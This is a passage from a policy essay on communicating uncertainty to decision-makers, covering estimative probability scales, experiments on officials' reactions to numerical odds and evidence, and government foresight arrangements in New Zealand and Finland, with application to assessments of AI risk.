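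Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave each of five phrases a range of odds, but Kent gave up trying to make it standard. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Kent accepted their practical objection that a reader who uses words loosely will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose it. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

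British intelligence analysts now use a scale like Kent's, called the probability yardstick. According to the Ministry of Defence, its intelligence staff developed the first version in the early 2000s. The current version comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| British term | British range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
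| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | None | None |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | None | None |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

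A British analyst would call a 90% chance "highly likely", while Kent would have called it "almost certain", so a scale helps only readers who have it in front of them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people understood scales based on evidence of how readers interpret each word better than they understood the official scales then in use, including the British one.

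The government prefers words because a figure such as 55% could look more precise than the evidence allows. That worry is reasonable for most intelligence, but the yardstick is badly suited to catastrophes because "remote chance" covers everything from almost zero to 5%. A minister told only that the chance of disaster was remote could not tell whether to pay for a precaution that breaks even at 2%. The National Risk Register handles small risks better because it has three bands below 5%.

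Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on their sources, their methods and how quickly the subject is changing. This is useful for AI because an analyst might think a loss of control unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement. A minister who knew this would expect the estimate to change.

Kent's essay could also be used to defend the vague wording in official reports on AI. He wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all, as a signal to make contingency plans. The Government Office for Science could say that its warning of "potentially even existential harms" does this. But Kent added that the signal fails if readers have already seen many minor "possibles", and reports on AI often say that things "could" or "may" happen.

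The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, written for intelligence analysts, offer a remedy that doesn't require figures. They say analysts should explain how a key judgement differs from the one in an earlier assessment and, where appropriate, what evidence would make them more or less certain. If the 2026 AI scenarios had compared their view of existential harm with the one in the 2023 paper, readers would know whether official opinion had changed or only the wording.

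### Do figures change what officials decide?

Some analysts fear that stating odds as numbers makes a guess look like science and pushes leaders into rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on about 3,000 members of the public who took part online. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some saw the odds in words, and others saw a number from the middle of the range that each word covers. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the operation and for waiting for more information.

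The figures didn't make people more reckless. Among 199 officials at the Air University, who read only the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with figures, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with figures. Support for action was also lower with figures in the online group. But among 208 officials at the National War College, who read three scenarios, the overall difference in support was small enough to be due to chance. So the evidence that figures don't encourage recklessness is stronger than the evidence that they make officials more cautious.

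One possible reason for the extra caution, which the experiment did not test, is that people can combine probabilities given as numbers but not those given as words. In one version of the scenario, participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive, which sounds promising. The other participants read 65% and 80% instead, which multiply to a 52% chance of success.

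Warnings about AI often depend on several steps too. In 2023, the Government Office for Science listed three that AI systems would have to complete to pose an existential threat. Suppose each step had a 65% chance once the one before it had happened. On the yardstick, each step would be "likely", but all three together would be "unlikely", at 27%. Describing the chance of each step only in words can therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance that all of them will happen.

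In the experiment, caution meant not launching a raid. What it would mean for AI is less clear, because a cautious minister might hold back a powerful AI system or might refuse to pay for a precaution until the evidence improved. The hostage scenario also mostly used middling odds, and nobody had to react to a 1% chance of losing everything.

Officials found it harder to produce figures than to read them. In a second experiment, the War College group and another online group judged the chance that various statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Friedman and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so overconfidence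 is heavily penalized.

Officials who gave figures scored 14% worse on average than those who picked words from a list, because they gave extreme answers too readily. Other ways of converting the words into figures reduced the gap to between 6 and 11%. Among people who scored better than the median, the difference was not significant.

Poor forecasters therefore account for most of the harm, and training may help them. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A department that wants probabilities in its AI reports could give the work to trained people whose earlier forecasts it has checked. It need not worry much about losing public trust, since experiments have found that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly.

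### Do policymakers change their minds by the right amount?

Even a clear probability helps only if the reader gives it the right weight. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as officials who run government programmes, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much an aid programme would raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to the possible results. They then saw invented findings that were better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no margins of error, and estimated again.

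Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the margins of error, although that result was less consistent. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six studies, a typical participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points when the evidence justified 4.1. The participant's range of plausible results would be 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

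If ministers treat evidence on AI in the same way, a report that a safety technique works will influence them more than a report that it fails. But these participants were judging programmes meant to help children, and people may react differently to a threat. Another experiment, on Brazilian officials, found no such preference for good news.

Presentation made some difference. Participants weighed a result more appropriately when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. AI reports could similarly give a count, such as "eight of the 40 experts put the chance above 10%". This is probably easier to weigh than a statistical range, although it would give readers the experts' opinions without showing how good the experts are.

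In another part of the experiment, participants helped divide real money between two aid programmes and further research. When the results for one programme, cash transfers, had wide margins of error, participants gave it 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave 5.7 points more to research. Officials who read a very uncertain assessment of AI may similarly pay for another study before a precaution, which is sensible if the study will finish before the danger arrives.

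### What did the Brazilian mayors do?

The experiments with raids and aid programmes measured opinions, but Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, also measured what governments did. At a national convention in 2016, they invited 881 randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute talk and did not invite 937 others. The speaker described research showing that reminder letters from the council make people more likely to pay their taxes, and the mayors received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their town was sending reminders.

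About 32% of towns whose mayors weren't invited to the talk were using the policy it covered. Attending raised the chance that a mayor's town used it by 10 percentage points, a large effect for a 45-minute talk. But only 38% of invited mayors attended, so being invited raised the chance by only about four points on average. When a government publishes a report and hopes ministers will read it, that is more like sending the invitation than giving the talk.

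In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 local officials, mainly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results, and about three quarters changed their estimates afterwards. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by nearly enough. On a standard calculation, the larger study in one pair deserved about 11 times the relative weight of the smaller, but the officials gave it less than twice as much.

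Mayors who could not stand for re-election seemed just as likely as those who could to attend the talk and start sending letters. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that politicians don't need an electoral reward to adopt a useful policy. But only 16% of the mayors could not stand again, so the comparison is not very precise.

The experiment doesn't show why the talk worked. The research may have persuaded the mayors, or some of them may simply have learned from the talk that reminder letters existed. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation from them without any evidence might have had a similar effect.

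### From reminder letters to AI policy

A tax reminder letter is about the easiest policy a politician could adopt, because it costs little, upsets few people and brings in money within the mayor's term. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and several experiments had shown that letters produce it. A law on advanced AI would be expensive for powerful companies, and its main benefit might be preventing a disaster, which nobody can test in a randomised trial.

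Some decisions about AI are much more like the letter. A minister could name a lead department for loss of control, create a form for companies to report incidents, or include an AI failure in the next emergency exercise. These steps are cheap, and officials would know within months whether they had taken them. The Brazilian results are a fair guide to such decisions, and they suggest that someone should explain the steps to the minister in person and provide ready-to-use instructions.

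The results are a poor guide to decisions about a treaty or a licensing system. Some mayors apparently lacked information, whereas a minister who rejects a strict AI law may understand the danger and think that growth or competition with China matters more. Better information could still affect how the minister weighs those aims, but it would be unreasonable to expect a ten-point rise from a 45-minute talk.

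The three studies also differ from long-range AI assessments in timescale. People in the studies reacted to something they could picture, such as a raid or a school. Readers of an assessment of AI in 2050 have to weigh systems that don't exist against what they would have to give up now. A better test would give ministers' advisers the same AI warning with a deadline of either two or 20 years, and record which precautions they recommended.

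### Relevant, credible and fair

The most widely used account of why some assessments succeed comes from environmental policy. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and six colleagues studied how scientific advice had affected decisions on problems such as air pollution, farming and water supply. They concluded that advice is more likely to influence people who find it relevant to their decisions (salience), scientifically trustworthy (credibility), and fair in how its authors treated different interests and views (legitimacy).

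Whether an assessment leads to action depends on how the people who are supposed to act judge it. A scientifically excellent report can still fail because it arrives after the decision, or because a government thinks its rivals wrote it. A safety researcher might trust a report because independent academics wrote it, while an official in a poorer country might distrust the same report because nobody from that country took part.

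The three qualities can conflict. Inviting engineers from the leading companies to contribute to an AI report brings in technical knowledge that outsiders lack, but critics may think the companies influenced the conclusions. Consulting every government may lead more of them to accept the process, but the work takes longer and the evidence becomes dated. A frank assessment written for one prime minister can be highly relevant to that person but look one-sided to everyone else.

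*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), by Mitchell, Cash and others, treats an assessment as a continuing process more than a document. Scientists and officials who talk while the work is under way can agree on which questions matter and correct misunderstandings early. The repeated assessments of the ozone layer fit this description well, as does the work of AISI, which briefed ministers for months before it wrote to Burnham.

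The evidence consists mainly of case studies, so it can't show how much each quality contributes. The reasoning can also be circular. A minister who dislikes a report's conclusions may attack its methods, and a researcher who interviews the minister would then record that the report lacked credibility. ODNI's claim that the cancelled edition of *Global Trends* broke analytic standards might be an example of such an attack, since ODNI named no specific fault. Relevance is the easiest of the three qualities to check in advance, because authors can ask officials which decisions they face and when.

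### Who has to answer?

Most governments can leave a long-range report unanswered. Rules in New Zealand and Finland make this harder. New Zealand's rules focus on publication, while Finland's also require a reply.

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 requires the chief executive of each department, a civil servant, to publish a long-term insights briefing at least every three years. The Department of Corrections' *Long-Term Insights Briefing 2026* (2026) explains that departments must cover medium- and long-term trends, risks and opportunities, and give impartial analysis, including policy options. They do so independently of ministers, and the briefings are not government policy. Departments consult the public on the subject and then on a draft. A minister must present the finished briefing to Parliament, where a committee can examine it. Under the 2020 act, ministers did not have to accept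 or reject any options.

In Finland, the government writes a Report on the Future once each parliamentary term, normally every four years. Parliament's Committee for the Future, which has 17 members from across the parties, examines it and drafts Parliament's reply. The government must then report on what it has done about the positions Parliament adopts. The committee was set up in 1993 and became permanent in 2000.

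| | New Zealand, under the 2020 act | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Each department's chief executive | The government |
| How often | At least every three years | Once a parliamentary term |
| Who chooses the subject | The department, after consulting the public | The government |
| Who must answer | Nobody, though a committee can examine the briefing | Parliament, and then the government on Parliament's positions |
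| Does it commit ministers? | No | It states the government's own view |

Each system protects against a different failure. New Zealand's ministers can't easily stop a department from publishing an unwelcome briefing, a protection that would have helped *Global Trends*. But they can ignore the briefing once it is published. Finnish ministers have to endorse a view of the future and then hear Parliament's response. But they choose the subject, so they can avoid embarrassing ones.

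Finland's 2009 report, on climate and energy, is the one most likely to have influenced policy. In it, the government set a goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, and Parliament put that figure into law in 2015. But European Union leaders backed cuts of 80 to 95% in the same month as the report, so Finland would probably have adopted a similar target without the report.

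Studies of the Finnish committee have found that it gets MPs from different parties to discuss distant problems, but they have found less evidence that it changes laws. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, 2020) found that its influence in Parliament is mainly indirect. The committee rarely handles bills, so its members have to persuade colleagues on the committees that do. Under this arrangement, the MPs who consider AI's long-term dangers would not be the ones with the power to amend an AI bill.

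New Zealand had held only one round of the briefings by October 2025, according to the broadcaster RNZ (2025). That is not enough to tell whether departments learn from the exercise or merely comply with it.

### New Zealand's argument over 34 briefings

New Zealand's politicians began changing the system before a second round was complete. RNZ (2026) reported that a bill MPs were debating in March 2026 would replace 34 separate briefings with one from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026) took effect on 3 June, though the final law may differ from the bill RNZ described. The Public Service Commission (2026) said the changes aimed to clarify the public service's role, strengthen performance and improve accountability.

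There is a good argument for fewer briefings. Thirty-four in three years is almost one a month, and MPs are unlikely to read them all closely. Some risks also cross departmental boundaries. The spread of AI affects defence, energy, health and employment, and four departments could each assume that another will cover loss of control. A single report from the centre of government could deal with the whole problem.

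The department that would write a single short report works for the prime minister, so one decision could be enough to leave a subject out. With 34 authors, a minister who wanted to suppress a subject would have to persuade many chief executives. A short report also has less space, so AI might get only two pages alongside subjects such as housing and ageing.

The parliamentary committee that examined the bill heard from 94 people and organisations, 68 of whom opposed it (New Zealand Parliament, 2025). Most submissions focused on the removal of diversity rules, so these figures don't measure opinion on the briefings. Some submissions questioned how the bill would help the public service keep a long-term focus, and the Clerk of the House, who runs Parliament's administration, raised concerns about the new process for briefings.

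The *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings (LTIBs) and the Public Service Amendment* from the Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group, proposed that departments write joint briefings for each sector, with the prime minister's department coordinating them. This compromise would reduce the number of briefings without giving one office full control. It would suit AI only if AI counted as its own sector.

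### What do governments with good foresight share?

*Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) compared countries with established foresight programmes, including Finland and Singapore. The Government Office for Science commissioned the study from the School of International Futures, a British organisation that trains governments in foresight. The study grouped the countries' common features under culture, people, structures and processes. Leaders ask for long-range work and use it, trained staff carry it out, a central team connects departments, and regular procedures bring the results into policymaking.

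These features support one another. A central team will write reports that nobody requests if no leader wants its work, and even an enthusiastic leader will get poor reports if the staff are untrained. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that copying a single part, such as Finland's committee, would produce the same results.

It also admits that there is little evidence of foresight's impact. Governments seldom record which decisions a report changed, and a study of successful programmes can't show whether less successful ones had the same features. Singapore's central team may improve the government's decisions, or the government may have been more willing to set up the team because it already planned well.

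Someone has to collect better evidence of influence before the outcome is known. When a department receives an AI assessment, it could record what it already plans to do, then publish any changes a year later with the reasons for them. Officials might exaggerate the report's effect to please its authors, but outsiders would have a starting point for comparison. This would take little work, and it would show what the department had already planned, which is often unclear and makes influence hard to establish.

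### Should an assessment recommend anything?

People who write assessments disagree about whether to propose policies. Those who want only a neutral review of the evidence have a strong case on AI, because governments differ so much on regulation. A government that opposes new rules can still accept a description of what AI systems can do, but it might reject that evidence if the same document called for a licensing system. Neutral analysts can also serve the next administration, which may want the opposite policy.

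Neutrality also leaves political decisions to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. Scientists can estimate how much delaying a model's release would reduce a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much economic growth that reduction is worth. Authors who want a particular policy may also slant the evidence towards it, perhaps without noticing. David Sencer's swine flu memo, which asked for a vaccination programme, made a pandemic sound more likely than most of the experts thought.

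One argument for including recommendations is that they save work for ministers, who have little time. A minister who finishes a neutral report still has to work out what to do, and doing nothing is the easiest choice. The US commission on AI saved Congress that work by supplying draft legislation. Recommendations are also harder to evade. A minister can welcome a neutral report and then do nothing, but if a report proposes a specific action by a set date, journalists and MPs can ask whether the minister accepts it.

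Authors who say they are neutral still decide which dangers to include, which experts to quote and how prominently to discuss extinction. Leaving out recommendations can hide those judgements, while a firm proposal at least shows readers what the authors want.

The evidence doesn't clearly show whether specific recommendations make a response more likely. The Brazilian mayors adopted a specific policy after a talk, but the policy served a goal they already had. The US commission's proposals did best when they served competition, which Congress also wanted. Gladstone's plan was specific too, but no agency is known to have adopted it. Recommendations seem to help most when a government shares the aim but lacks a method. A government that doesn't share the aim may just find more to reject in a detailed plan.

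New Zealand's rule that briefings must include policy options is one compromise between the two. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke similarly argued that experts can widen the range of choices and leave politicians to pick. But a minister given a list of options can choose the cheapest and claim to have followed the advice.

Authors could attach a condition to each option. They might write that an emergency shutdown system for data centres is worth its cost if the chance of needing it in the next ten years is above 2%, and then give the range of expert estimates. A minister would still decide, but would have to reject either the estimates or the arithmetic to justify doing nothing. The authors would need to put a price on the harm, which is possible for a power cut but very difficult for extinction.

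Governments could also have scientists review the evidence and a different group propose policies. Carter's officials did this with the Global 2000 Report, but their recommendations came too late for him to act on, so the evidence review and the policy proposals need to appear at about the same time.
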